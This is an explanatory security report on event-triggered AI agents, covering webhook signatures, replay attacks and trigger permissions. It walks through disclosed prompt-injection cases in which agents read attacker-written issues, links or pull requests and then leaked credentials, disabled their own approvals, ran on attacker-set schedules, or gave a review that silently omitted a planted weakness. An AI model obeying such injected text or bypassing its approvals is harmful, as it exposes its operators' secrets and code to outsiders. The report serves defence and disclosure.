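# Security of event-triggered AI agents: serverless functions, message queues and orchestrators

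## How does an event start an agent, and what does each step trust?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. It can search a mailbox, query a database or run code, then use the result to choose its next action. Software starts an event-triggered agent when an email arrives, a monitoring system raises an alarm or a scheduled time comes, whereas a chat assistant waits for a user to type a request.

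The systems that start event-triggered agents are older than agents. Cloud providers built them for ordinary programs, which do the same thing each time, and many of the security practices for these systems rely on that predictability.

An *event* is a record that something happened, which one system sends to start work in another. A *trigger* is the rule that starts a program when a matching event arrives, and a *webhook* is a web address that another service calls to deliver an event. The program is often a *serverless function*, which is code that a cloud provider runs for each event or batch of events, on machines the customer does not manage. Services that run these functions include AWS Lambda, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and Microsoft's Azure Functions.

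A *message broker* often sits between the sender and the *consumer*, which is the function, worker or agent that receives a message and acts on it. The broker stores messages until a consumer is ready for them. A *queue* delivers each message to one consumer, while a *topic* sends a copy to every subscriber. Larger systems add an *orchestrator*, software that decides when and where tasks run. Airflow runs the steps of a workflow in order, Kubernetes places packaged programs on a group of machines, and Ray spreads Python work across many computers. An orchestrator accepts new work and changes through its *control interface*, an API or dashboard. Every run has an *execution identity*, the account or role whose permissions it uses.

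### An invoice arrives

Suppose a company has an email address for supplier invoices. When an email arrives, the mail service calls a webhook, which puts a message with the email's text on a queue. A serverless function takes the message and starts an agent, whose standing instructions are to match the invoice to an order and reply if something is missing. The agent can read the finance files and send mail.

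| Step | What the system can check | What the company takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Email reaches the inbox | Sending domain, spam score | Everything in the body and attachments |
| Mail service calls the webhook | A signature on the call | That a genuine call carries a harmless email |
| Webhook code writes to the queue | Permission to write to that queue | That only the webhook code uses this permission |
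| Function takes the message | Which queues and services may start the function | That the message is new and has the expected form |
| Function starts the agent | Length, format, perhaps known attack phrases | That the model will treat the email as material to work on |
| Agent reads files and sends mail | Permissions of the execution identity | That the action serves the company |

Most of the checks verify the system that made the last call. A valid signature shows that the mail service called the webhook, but not what the email's author intended. Even that information may be lost at the next step, because the queue identifies the webhook code as the sender. Unless the designers pass along the *origin*, a record of who wrote the content that started the run, the last function cannot distinguish a stranger's text from a colleague's.

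AWS's *How Lambda processes records from stream and queue-based event sources* describes two ways an event can start a function. With a direct trigger, the service where something happened pushes the event to Lambda and stores the rule for doing so. With a queue, Lambda runs pollers that keep checking for new messages and gather them into batches. Lambda invokes the function when a time window closes, the batch is full or the payload reaches 6 MB. For Amazon's own queue service, the default window is zero seconds, so work starts as soon as a message is available. When someone sets up a trigger in the web console, AWS automatically adds the required permission to the function's access policy, so a person can let a new service start the function without having read the policy.

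Delivery is "at least once", so a function sometimes receives the same message twice. If the function returns an error, Lambda by default retries the entire batch until the function succeeds or the messages expire. AWS therefore urges customers to make their functions idempotent, so that processing the same event a second time changes nothing. This is easy enough for code that writes one row per invoice number. It is harder for an agent, because it cannot unsend an email, and on the second run the model may word the reply differently or choose another action.

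### Why an agent differs from an ordinary consumer

A conventional invoice program extracts and stores the supplier number, amount and due date. If the supplier types a request into the remarks field, the program stores it as text and has no code that would act on it.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) studies four open-source agents of the kind that OpenClaw made popular, which are general assistants that people run on their own machines and extend with third-party add-ons. The paper simplifies their design to a loop. The agent waits for an event, which may be a message, a webhook call or a timer, and fetches the relevant history and memory. It then builds a system prompt from its identity, its memory and the descriptions of its tools, and uses the event as the user prompt. If the model's answer contains a tool call, the surrounding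 software executes it, appends the result to the conversation and calls the model again, until the task ends or the agent reaches a step limit.

The event therefore takes the place of a person's request. A gateway in front of the loop checks only who may talk to the agent, for instance against a list of permitted accounts. Past the gateway, all four agents put trusted and untrusted data into one shared context, which Pirch and colleagues liken to an operating system that fails to isolate its processes. They left out coding agents, whose environments are more tightly controlled, so the result does not necessarily apply to every hosted agent. But the invoice function has the same weakness if its author pastes the email straight into the prompt.

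Commercial products mix event data and instructions by design. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, a trigger sends the agent a payload, a message that can hold both the details of the event and instructions on what to do about it. According to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*, the agent follows both the author's general instructions and those in the payload. This lets an author give each trigger its own directions, but it also means that outside text can arrive in the same message as instructions the agent should follow. Microsoft (2026) warns that crafted input, through a user's prompt or an autonomous trigger, is a primary way to steer such an agent. The agent can take only actions its author has defined, but it still chooses which ones to take, in what order, and with what content.

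That openness makes an agent hard to secure in advance. *Agent-Sentry*, a 2026 paper, gives an example close to the invoice case, in which a user asks an email agent to summarise recent mail and nobody knows beforehand which functions the agent will call or what it will pass to them. *Security and governance*, AWS's guidance for serverless AI, likewise lists execution paths that change from run to run and autonomous tool calls among the differences between these systems and traditional applications.

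When an event starts an agent, no one is there to make the final decision. By contrast, an employee who asks a chatbot whether a message looks safe still decides, as *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) points out in its threat model for autonomous email agents. Anthropic's routines are an example of event-triggered agents. They are saved tasks for its coding agent, Claude Code, that start on a schedule, an API call or a GitHub event. According to Anthropic's guide to this research preview, *Automate work with routines*, a run has no approval prompts. A routine includes all of the owner's connected services unless the owner removes some, and the agent may use every tool in those services, including write tools. Its commits and messages appear under the owner's name. A caller can attach text such as an alert, which the routine receives as a literal string, not parsed into fields.

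By default, Anthropic lets the agent push code only to branches with a particular prefix and reach only approved internet domains. But a green mark in the list of runs means only that the session started and ended without an infrastructure error, so someone has to open the transcript to learn what the agent did.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

*Prompt injection* is text in an agent's input that the model follows as an instruction even though the agent's operator did not write it. The attacker doesn't need an account or password, so in the invoice example, a supplier only has to send an email.

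A *confused deputy* is a program that uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* takes the name from a timesharing company's compiler, which had permission to write usage statistics into its own directory. A user told the compiler to write debugging output to the billing file in that directory, and it overwrote the company's billing records.

Both ideas apply to the invoice agent. The supplier cannot open the finance files, but the agent can, and it reads what the supplier writes. Hardy attributed his compiler's problem to its having authority from two sources, the user and the system, which it could not keep apart. His remedy was a capability, a token that both names a file and grants the right to use it. The compiler would write debugging output using the token the user had supplied, so it could not write to the billing file by accident.

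David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks there may never be a complete remedy for prompt injection in language models. Databases once had a similar problem, in which data could be mistaken for commands, and programmers fixed it by sending the two separately so that the database engine could never run the data. A model has no such separation inside it, since it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. He calls models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to limit the damage instead of waiting for a cure.

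Under a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, a model that processes a party's text should have only that party's privileges. Applied strictly, the rule would break the invoice agent. The supplier has no right to read the finance files, so an agent reading the supplier's email couldn't read them either, and it couldn't match the invoice to an order. The company would have to split the work between one component that reads the email and another that looks up the order without ever seeing the supplier's free text.

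He is also wary of filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can keep rewording an attack. AWS's guidance still includes one, a function that searches prompts for suspicious wording before they reach the model. It may catch careless attempts, but relying on it for more seems unwise.

### Three kinds of fault

Not everything that goes wrong in these systems involves the model, and it helps to know who can repair what.

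A *software flaw* is code that does something its makers did not intend, for example a webhook that accepts a call with an empty signature. The maker issues a patch and the operator installs it. Pirch and colleagues count more than 100 entries for the agent software OpenClaw in the public CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities since OpenClaw's release in November 2025, five of them critical.

In a *misconfiguration*, the software works as documented but the operator has set it up too loosely. The company's queue might accept messages from any account, or the agent's role might cover all the finance files when the job needs only open orders. There will be no patch, because the software itself is not at fault. Hardy's compiler roughly fits this category. He insisted that its code was correct when written and became wrong when the system's operators gave it the extra permission.

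The third fault is a *design that is safe only on a trusted network*. Ray is the standard example, since its makers assume that everyone who can reach its control interface is allowed to run code there. The operator has to keep strangers out, and an event-triggered agent makes that harder. An agent that reads strangers' email and can make web requests from inside the company's network may follow an outsider's instructions there.

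Prompt injection doesn't fit neatly into any of these. A better model or prompt makes it rarer, but no patch removes it. Whether it does harm depends largely on the agent's permissions and the network around it, which the operator controls.

### Where the agents run, and why they wait

According to *TRENV-X* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a serverless platform starts a function by creating an isolated sandbox, loading the language runtime and libraries, and then running the customer's code. Most functions finish in under a second, and the platform keeps no state between runs. Agents fit this pattern badly because they spend nearly all their time waiting.

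Sreenivasa (2026), in *Held While Waiting*, measured how badly. She analysed 3,549 steps of customer-service agents, a step being one model call and the work around it. The agents waited a median of about 2.7 seconds for each reply and computed for an estimated 5 to 40 milliseconds. Amazon's agent-hosting service, Bedrock AgentCore, reserves for each conversation a microVM, a small virtual machine of its own. The average conversation lasted 33 seconds, but if the client does not close it the machine stays reserved for another 15 minutes, so the same traffic ties up 28 times as many machines. (Sreenivasa works at AWS and did the study independently.)

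In her simulation, putting 64 conversations into one environment cut the number of environments 59-fold. Sharing also removes a security boundary, because a hijacked run is no longer confined to its own machine and has to be contained by some other means. Of the nine platforms whose documentation she surveyed, the agent services of AWS and Microsoft give each session its own environment, while Google's shares one between sessions only if the agent's code is asynchronous.

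Ordinary Lambda functions have a default limit of 1,000 simultaneous runs per region. If each conversation occupied a function from start to finish, about thirty new conversations a second would reach that limit. The invoice agent therefore has a queue in front of it, which holds the excess messages when many suppliers write at once at the end of the month.

Slow tools can outlast a Lambda function, which may run for at most 900 seconds. In *FAME*, Kollorath, Jha and colleagues (2026) ran an agent that writes machine-learning code and sends it to an outside service for execution, which can take hours. When the function waited for the answer inside an AWS Step Functions workflow, it hit the limit in 3 of 10 rounds. Their system saves the agent's state to storage, shuts the function down, and starts it again when the outside service reports back. It completed every round, while keeping an ordinary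 virtual machine or AgentCore running throughout cost 35 to 81 times as much. They were testing their own design, but the time limit applies to every Lambda function.

AWS (2025) announced its version of this, durable functions, in December 2025 for multi-step applications and AI workflows. The functions record their progress in checkpoints and can pause for up to a year. According to AWS's *Lambda durable functions*, a pause incurs no compute charges. Sreenivasa reads the documentation to mean that a model call inside a step still occupies the function while it runs, so the saving comes from long waits, such as those for a slow tool or a person's approval.

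An agent that pauses and saves its state has more things to trust. The invoice agent might pause to ask a manager to approve a payment. In the scheme AWS describes, the function sends a callback ID to an outside system, which uses the ID to return a result and resume the run. The agent then has to trust that result and its sender, as well as the stored history that is loaded again. If a supplier's email planted malicious text in that history a week earlier, the model reads it again.

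## Who can trigger the agent, and how can an event be shown to be genuine?

An agent that waits for events needs an address where other systems can reach it, and an outsider who finds that address may be able to start the agent too. If the outsider forges an event showing that a manager has approved an invoice, the agent can pay the wrong person while working as its owner designed it.

### Addresses that anyone can call

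A webhook usually has to be open to the internet because the service that calls it is outside the company's network. Stripe, a payments company, uses its customers' webhooks to report events such as completed payments. It warns that an attacker can send fake events to an endpoint that doesn't verify them. The customer's system might then fulfil an order nobody paid for or give a stranger access to an account. In the invoice example, no step after the webhook would catch a forged email.

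Some developers rely on a long random web address that nobody could guess. This is weak protection because addresses end up in logs and configuration files. *Best practices for using webhooks*, GitHub's guide for programs that receive its events, tells developers to keep keys and other credentials out of the address and to verify each delivery with a shared secret.

A serverless function can also have its own web address, which AWS calls a function URL. If the owner turns authentication on, AWS accepts only calls signed with AWS credentials that have permission to invoke the function. With authentication off, AWS passes on every call. A payment provider normally has no credentials for its customer's AWS account, so a developer who wants to receive its events at a function URL turns authentication off. This is reasonable if the function's code checks the provider's signature before doing anything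 else. If the developer left out the check, or opened the address for a test and forgot about it, anyone on the internet can start the agent.

Unchecked calls also use up capacity. Rejecting a bad call takes milliseconds, but an agent that accepts one may run for half a minute, so a modest stream of fake events would exhaust Lambda's limit on simultaneous runs. The agent shares that limit with the account's other functions in the same region.

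### Policies that name only the service

Strangers can sometimes trigger a company's function through a cloud service even when the function is closed to the open internet. Each Lambda function has a policy that lists who may invoke it. If the company wants the invoice agent to start whenever a PDF arrives in a storage bucket on S3, Amazon's file storage service, the policy has to allow S3 to invoke the function. But all AWS customers share S3, so a policy that names only the service allows S3 to invoke the function on behalf of any of them.

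An attacker who knows the function's identifier can create a bucket in their own account, in the same region, and ask S3 to notify the company's function about each upload. S3 confirms that it has permission to invoke the function and accepts the request. Every file the attacker then uploads starts the company's agent. The identifier is hardly a secret, as it consists mainly of the region, the account number and the function's name.

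The event in this attack is genuine because S3 sent it after a file arrived, but the file is in the wrong bucket. The attacker chooses the file's name, which is part of the event, and if the function doesn't check which bucket the event came from, it may also download the file. Like Hardy's compiler, S3 uses a permission it holds for one customer to act for another.

The remedy is to add conditions to the policy. One names the resource that may cause the call, in this case the company's own bucket, and another names the account that owns it. For S3 the company needs both, because a bucket's identifier need not contain an account number. If the company deletes the bucket and somebody else registers the same name, a policy with only the first condition would accept events from the new owner. Someone who writes a policy by hand or copies it from a template can easily leave these conditions out,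 and no error message will appear because the trigger works without them. The conditions also don't restrict who may upload files to the company's bucket.

### How a signed webhook works

For calls from outside the cloud account, the usual defence is a signature that only someone with the shared secret can compute. Stripe documents its scheme step by step:

1. Stripe generates a secret for each endpoint, and the customer stores it with the receiving program.
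2. When something happens, Stripe joins the current time, a full stop and the message body into one string. It computes the HMAC-SHA256 of that string with the secret as the key, and sends the time and the result in a header alongside the body.
3. The receiver builds the same string from the header's time and the body it received, and computes its own HMAC-SHA256 with its copy of the secret.
4. The receiver compares the two results with a constant-time comparison. If they differ, it rejects the call.
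5. It compares the time in the header with its own clock and rejects the call if the gap is too large. Stripe's libraries allow five minutes by default.
6. It looks up the event's identifier in a store of those it has already processed, and ignores the event if it finds a match.

SHA-256 is a hash function, which turns a text of any length into 256 bits in such a way that any change to the text gives an unrelated result. HMAC, a hash-based message authentication code, applies the hash twice and mixes in the secret each time:

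HMAC(K, m) = H((K ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K ⊕ ipad) ‖ m))

H is SHA-256, m is the message and K is the secret, padded to 64 bytes. The symbol ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit (exclusive or), ‖ joins them end to end, and ipad and opad are fixed constants. The outer hash is needed because, with a single hash of the secret and message, someone who knew the result could work out the hash of a longer message that begins the same way, without knowing the secret.

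The receiver has to compute the HMAC over the bytes exactly as they arrived. *Verify signatures*, a guide from Zapier, which connects web applications, warns developers not to parse the JSON body and write it out again before checking, because the new text may differ in spacing or field order. A developer whose check rejects genuine events for this reason may be tempted to switch it off to get the integration working.

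The constant-time comparison in step 4 guards against guessing. An ordinary comparison stops at the first character that differs, so a guess with more correct characters at the start takes very slightly longer to reject. An attacker who could measure these time differences perfectly would need at most 16 tries for each of the 64 hexadecimal characters in a Stripe signature, or 1,024 in all, instead of up to 2²⁵⁶. Network delays blur the measurement, so the attacker has to repeat each guess many times. A constant-time comparison checks every character even after finding a mismatch, so the time it takes doesn't depend on how many characters are correct.

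Anyone who obtains the secret can sign events as if they were the service. Stripe therefore advises customers to change it periodically, and can keep the old secret valid for up to 24 hours while they update their code. It also publishes the IP addresses its calls come from and recommends accepting calls only from those. An attacker with the secret would then also have to call from one of Stripe's addresses.

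### Replaying a genuine event

In a replay attack, someone obtains a valid signed message and sends it again. Encryption makes it hard to copy a message as it travels between servers, but copies also exist in debugging logs and on proxies that decrypt traffic. In the timeline below, the attacker has found the 09:00 delivery in a log. The columns compare three receivers that all verify the signature.

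| Time | Call | Signature only | Signature and five-minute window | Signature, window and store of identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Mail service delivers an invoice | Agent runs | Agent runs | Agent runs |
| 09:02 | Attacker sends an exact copy | Agent runs | Agent runs | Rejected |
| 09:10 | Attacker sends the copy again | Agent runs | Rejected | Rejected |
| 09:11 | Attacker sends the copy with a new time | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |

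*Replay attack*, a guide from the webhook company Svix, explains that the copy passes because it is identical to a genuine message. Without the last two checks, the attacker can start the agent as often as they like until the secret changes. The call at 09:11 fails everywhere because the time is part of the signed string. The window limits the attacker to five minutes, and the store of identifiers blocks repeats during those minutes.

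The timestamp window depends on a correct clock. According to Svix's *Timestamp tolerance*, timestamp errors come far more often from clock drift on the receiving server than from replayed messages. Widening the window in response gives attackers more time to replay a message. In Stripe's libraries, setting the tolerance to zero turns the check off rather than making it stricter.

If the receiver stores event identifiers only to block replays, keeping them for about five minutes is enough. Handling retries requires keeping them longer, because Stripe retries failed deliveries for up to three days and signs each attempt with a new timestamp. Someone can also resend an event by hand for up to 30 days. These retries are genuine and pass the signature and time checks, so only the stored identifier can stop a second run.

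Agents are prone to unnecessary retries because they are slow. GitHub, for example, ends the connection and counts the delivery as failed if it gets no answer within 30 seconds, and an agent that works before answering will often miss that limit. The receiver should queue the event and answer at once. It also has to look up and record the event's identifier in a single operation, or two copies that arrive together may both be treated as new. If it records the identifier before the agent runs and the agent then crashes, a later retry will look like a duplicate and the work will never be done. It is safer to record "started" and "finished" separately and have a person check runs that started but did not finish.

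Services also differ in what they sign. According to Optimi's *Security guide*, Stripe signs the time and the body, while GitHub signs only the body. Standard Webhooks, an open specification that Svix and Zapier follow, covers the identifier, the time and the body. GitHub advises receivers to guard against replay with the delivery identifier it sends in a header. If the signature covers only the body, an attacker can replay a captured delivery with a new identifier, and the copy will look like a new event. A receiver can detect the copy by storing the signature itself, because an identical body always produces the same one.

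### A genuine event with a stranger's text

Even with all these checks, the invoice company doesn't know whether to trust the person who wrote the email, because the mail service signs a fraudster's email exactly as it signs a regular supplier's.

The same is true of GitHub. On most public repositories (a repository is a project's store of code and discussion), anyone with an account can open an issue (a public report or request). GitHub then sends a genuine event containing whatever that person wrote, and if an agent reads it, the person can use the text to try to take control of the model. The event names the account that caused it, so the receiver can check whether that account should be allowed to start the agent. Anthropic's GitHub Action for Claude Code did this check incorrectly.

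The Action runs Claude Code in response to events in a repository, for example to sort new issues or review pull requests (proposed changes to the code). GitHub starts the run on its own systems, so an outsider can't forge the event. The run is worth attacking because, according to Anthropic, the GitHub app that the Action relies on can change a repository's files, issues and pull requests. By default, therefore, only people with write access to the repository were supposed to be able to start it.

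*Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) showed that the check also accepted every account whose name ended in "[bot]", without looking up its permissions. GitHub gives such names to apps, which are automated accounts that outside programs use to access the site. Anyone can register an app, install it on their own repository, and use it to open an issue in any public repository, even one where nobody has installed the app. An issue opened this way came from a "[bot]" account, so it passed the check and started the Action. The exception presumably seemed safe because a repository's administrators decide which apps to install there.

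In the Action's tag mode, where a person calls the agent by mentioning it, the code also checked with GitHub whether the account belonged to a human. Agent mode, which runs a prepared prompt, lacked this second check. RyotaK used text in an issue to make the agent reveal credentials from its environment, which an attacker could exchange for a token with write access to the repository. Anthropic used a similar workflow in the repository that holds the Action's own code, so an attacker could have changed the Action for every project that depended on it.

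RyotaK of the security company GMO Flatt Security reported the flaw on 12 January 2026. Anthropic fixed it four days later by adding the human check to agent mode. Anthropic rated the vulnerabilities he reported 7.8 out of 10 and paid him $4,800 in total.

A second problem took longer to fix. The Action has a setting that lets people without write access start it. Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues used this setting to let anyone start the Action, although the documentation described the setting as risky. On 17 February, attackers exploited a similar misconfiguration at Cline, another coding agent. RyotaK does not report any attack that used the "[bot]" flaw. He advises against letting everyone start the Action, even for runs with few permissions, partly because he has found around 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's own permission controls. Anthropic had fixed the problems he describes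 by version 1.0.94, but projects that use the open setting still let strangers send text to the agent.

### Text that arrives after approval

RyotaK also found that checking the account was not enough if the text could change afterwards. An attacker who obtained a token for editing issues could wait for a trusted person to open an issue that triggered the agent, then rewrite it before the agent fetched it. The agent would read the attacker's text under the trusted person's name. Anthropic responded by making the Action ignore issues and comments edited after the trigger.

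That fix depends on knowing exactly when the trigger happened. Jha, in *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run*, found a way to change the trigger time that version 1.0.185 used. Some projects start the agent by labelling an issue. When a maintainer did this, the Action checked the maintainer's permission but took the trigger time from the most recent use of that label in the issue's history, whoever had applied it.

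In Jha's example, a maintainer applies the label at 10:01. A collaborator can manage labels but can't change code, and so can't start the agent. The collaborator adds a comment at 10:02, then removes the label and puts it back at 10:03. The run that the maintainer approved now takes 10:03 as its starting time and includes the comment, so the collaborator can choose part of what the agent reads in an approved run.

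Jha, of the security company CodeAnt AI, ran the Action's unmodified code against simulated GitHub responses, and the comment entered the prompt only when the collaborator reapplied the same label. He then connected the agent software to a local test repository and a stand-in for the model. The maintainer's task was to copy a value from the discussion into a file, and the collaborator's value ended up in the repository. These tests are good evidence of the flaw in the Action but weaker evidence of how often real projects are exposed, since the attack needs a label trigger, a collaborator with the right role, good timing and a task in which the added text matters.

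Anthropic confirmed the problem on 13 August 2026 and rated it 7.5, but Jha knew of no fixed version when he finished his write-up on 24 August. He mainly recommends keeping the identity of the approved event from the permission check through to the collection of text. Matching the account that applied the label would only partly help, since the same maintainer may apply a label twice. Until a fix arrives, projects can restrict who may apply the trigger label.

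### Schedules that an outsider sets up

A timer can be an unsafe trigger even though no outside message starts the run, because someone has to create the schedule and decide what the agent does each time. AgentForger, a flaw in OpenAI's workspace agents that the security company Zenity disclosed in July 2026, let an outsider do both.

Workspace agents are agents that a company's employees build in ChatGPT by describing what they want. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), they can use connected services such as mail and file storage and can run on schedules. By default, an agent needs a person's approval before it writes to those services, though its builder can change that setting.

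Zenity Labs' *AgentForger Part 1* traces the attack to the web page where employees build agents. The page accepted a prompt as part of its address, and as soon as it loaded it submitted that prompt to the builder. An attacker could therefore write the instructions into an ordinary-looking ChatGPT link and email it to an employee. The employee had to be logged in, have access to workspace agents and have connected at least one service, such as Outlook or Slack, in the past. After the click, the builder did the rest:

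- It created an agent and attached the services the employee had already connected, so no new consent screen appeared.
- It set approvals to "Never ask".
- It published the agent and gave it a schedule.
- It ran the agent at once in preview mode, which acts on the real accounts.

After the first click, the attacker needed nothing more from the employee. On each later run, the agent looked in the employee's inbox for emails from the attacker, carried out the tasks in them and emailed back the results.

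According to Zenity Labs, the builder created several hourly schedules for the agent, each offset by five minutes from the one before. Together they started the agent every five minutes, the interval given in The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent*, which counted twelve schedules. The Hacker News reported a run every hour, which is how often each schedule ran.

Zenity Labs classes AgentForger as cross-site request forgery, an attack in which a link or page makes a logged-in person's browser send a request that the person didn't intend. Websites usually defend against it with a token, a random value that they place in their own pages and require with each request. (Stripe notes that developers may have to turn this protection off for a webhook's address, because Stripe's servers have no such token. The signature shows that those requests are genuine.) A token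 might not have stopped AgentForger, because ChatGPT's own page submitted the prompt and could have sent the token with it. Requiring the employee to read the prompt and press a button would have given them a chance to notice the attack.

Zenity reported the flaw on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI fixed it on 8 June. According to Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026), the fix removed the URL parameter that contained a prompt. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* reported no evidence that anyone had abused the flaw.

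Removing the parameter stops attackers from sending text to the builder through a link. Zenity Labs also criticised the builder for letting the same prompt change approval settings and schedules, and it reports no change to this behaviour. An attacker who found another way to get text to the builder might still be able to switch off the approvals that should restrain the agent.

OpenAI's own scheduler starts each scheduled run under the employee's account, so checking the run's authenticity wouldn't help either. A company has to control and monitor the creation of schedules. Administrators can restrict who may build and publish agents and which write actions are available, and OpenAI's logs record when someone creates, changes or deletes a trigger. According to OpenAI's overview, nearly all entries reach the log within 30 minutes. An agent that starts every five minutes could therefore run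 about six times before an administrator could see its trigger in the log.

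## How can the text of a genuine event take control of the agent?

Even after a company confirms that an event is genuine, new and caused by an approved account, the event may contain text from an outsider. Programmers knew about this problem before AI agents existed.

### Event injection before agents

Many companies put a web application firewall in front of their websites to block requests that look like known attacks, such as a form field containing a database command. A file upload, a queue message or an email can start a serverless function without passing through the website, so the firewall never inspects it. *Event Injection*, a post on serverless security last updated in January 2019, counted 47 event sources that could start an AWS Lambda function. Their formats differ, and some deliver records compressed and encoded, so a firewall could not interpret those records even if they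 passed through it.

In the post's main example, the attack is in a file name. A function ran after every upload to a storage bucket and recorded the file's name in a database by pasting it into a command. One uploaded file had a name containing a second command, so the assembled text would have added one record and then deleted every record in the table. Whoever uploads a file chooses its name, but a programmer might well trust the name because it arrives in an event from Amazon's own storage service.

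Sending the command and the file name to the database separately, the remedy that David C describes, prevents this kind of injection completely.

### What changes when a model reads the event

In 2025 and 2026, researchers published a series of attacks on agents in GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running a project's scripts. A project's maintainers write *workflows*, files that list the steps to run and the events that start them. Google used one to label new issues in the public repository of Gemini CLI, its coding agent. Whenever anyone opened an issue, GitHub started the workflow, and a Gemini model read the issue and chose its labels.

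As the usual precaution against injection, the workflow stored the issue's title and body in environment variables, which are named values that a script can read without running them as commands. Daelman pointed out in *PromptPwnd*, a December 2025 post for the security company Aikido, that this protects only the script. The workflow also inserted the text into the model's prompt, where the model read it alongside the maintainers' instructions.

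Filtering is also harder here, because an instruction to a model can be any sentence in any language, whereas database commands have a fixed grammar. The possible damage is wider too, because an agent can do whatever its tools allow, while the attacker with the file name was limited to database commands.

The old kind of injection can also happen after the model has answered. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes two routes. In "Prompt-to-Agent" injection, the outsider's text steers an agent's own tools. In "Prompt-to-Script" injection, the workflow passes the model's answer to a later script, which trusts it. In one of the paper's examples, a workflow in OpenAI's Codex repository gave a new issue to the model, took the suggested labels from its answer and applied them with a script. The model needs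 no tools on this route, so a program that only asks for a summary is exposed if it pastes that summary into a command.

### Three conditions for a dangerous event

An outsider who steers an agent can steal something if three conditions hold:

1. Outsiders can write some of the content that the agent reads.
2. The agent holds secrets, or has tools powerful enough to reach them.
3. The agent has some way to send data out.

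Lisichkin (2026), in *My Agentic Trust Issues*, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", a term from Simon Willison. The invoice agent meets all three conditions by design, because it reads a supplier's email, opens the finance files and replies to the supplier. An agent on a public GitHub repository almost always meets the third condition, because anyone can read the comments it posts. Removing a condition usually means dividing the job between components.

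The third condition matters only for theft, and an outsider can do harm without it. In *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026), Claude reviewed a pull request that added a security check with a deliberate weakness, an ordinary comparison where the code needed a constant-time one. The pull request also contained an instruction file stating that a separate team reviewed such comparisons. Claude raised only other matters, but it flagged the weakness when the researchers left the file out. Nothing secret left the machine, but a maintainer who relied on the review would have accepted flawed code.

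### Repeated attacks on Gemini CLI

Google's issue-sorting agent met all three conditions. It had access to a Gemini API key, a Google Cloud access token and a GitHub token that could change issues and pull requests. It was allowed to run commands that could print text and view, edit or comment on an issue. Daelman copied the workflow into a private repository with test credentials and submitted a bug report with instructions added below it. The model followed them and wrote the credentials into the issue body, where anyone could have read them if the repository had been public.

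Google fixed this within four days of Aikido's report. Daelman writes that the same pattern affected at least five Fortune 500 companies, but doesn't give a number of repositories, and only some of the workflows had a confirmed route to an attack. (Aikido sells a scanner for such problems, as does Pillar Security, Lisichkin's company.)

In April 2026 Lisichkin found that Google's agents were still open to the same kind of attack, which Pillar named TrustIssues. He began with draco, another public Google repository where a new issue started a Gemini agent. The agent ran in a mode that approves every tool call automatically. Text in an issue made it read the environment variables of its parent process and write them into the issue. The variables included a live Gemini API key and credentials for OIDC, a protocol that workflows use to prove their identity to other services. Lisichkin blanked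 the issue at once, and Google mitigated the problem in less than a day.

The maintainers of the Gemini CLI repository had seen some of the danger. They withheld the GitHub token from the agent and noted in a comment that this step handled untrusted input. However, an earlier step, which copies the project's files onto the machine, had saved the same token to disk, where the agent could read it. The token couldn't change the project's code, but it could start other workflows. One of those had permission to change code and let whoever started it choose which version of the project to run. An attacker could have chosen their own version, which would then have collected that workflow's more powerful token.

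With that second token, an attacker could have added code to a tool whose repository has more than 100,000 stars on GitHub. Pillar demonstrated the full chain on copies of the workflows in its own account, after relaxing the instructions that Google had given the model. The demonstration is therefore good evidence of what a hijacked agent could have done, but weaker evidence of how easily someone could have hijacked Google's agent. The draco test, however, worked on Google's live system.

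Pillar rates the flaw 10 out of 10 for severity. It found the same workflow in at least eight other Google repositories, and traced its spread outside Google back to Google's example templates and best-practices page. Google disabled the workflow in several repositories the day after the first report and published a fix a week later. Before the fix, the mode that approved every call ignored the list of permitted commands, so the agent could run any command even if a maintainer had listed only one harmless one. The fixed version enforces the list.

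### The same pattern at other vendors

*Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) describes an attack that Guan tested on three vendors' agents with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. The name plays on "command and control", the servers attackers usually use to direct hijacked machines. This attack needs no such server because the instructions arrive and the stolen data leaves through GitHub. All three agents could run commands on a machine that also held the project's credentials.

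| Agent | What started it | What leaked, and where | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | A pull request, whose title went straight into the prompt | Anthropic API key and GitHub token, in a comment and the run's log | Rated it 9.4 out of 10, blocked one command, expanded the documentation and paid $100 |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | An issue and the comments on it | Gemini API key, in a public comment | Added warnings to the system prompt and paid $1,337 |
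| GitHub's Copilot agent | A maintainer assigning an issue to Copilot | Four credentials, in a file that the agent added to a pull request | Called it a known limitation of the design and paid $500 |

Guan does not count affected repositories. He acknowledges that the Claude case is limited because GitHub by default gives no secrets to a workflow when the pull request comes from a *fork*, a copy of the repository under an outsider's account. Maintainers have to choose a trigger that lifts this restriction, and some do so that the agent can review outside contributions.

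Copilot had the strongest protection, with three defences around the model. GitHub removed sensitive variables from the process in which Copilot runs commands, but a command could still read them from neighbouring processes. A scanner searched the agent's changes for credentials but missed them because the agent had encoded them. A firewall blocked unknown websites but had to allow GitHub, where the data went. The maintainer who assigned the issue saw only an innocent request because the instructions were in an HTML comment, which GitHub's normal page view does not display.

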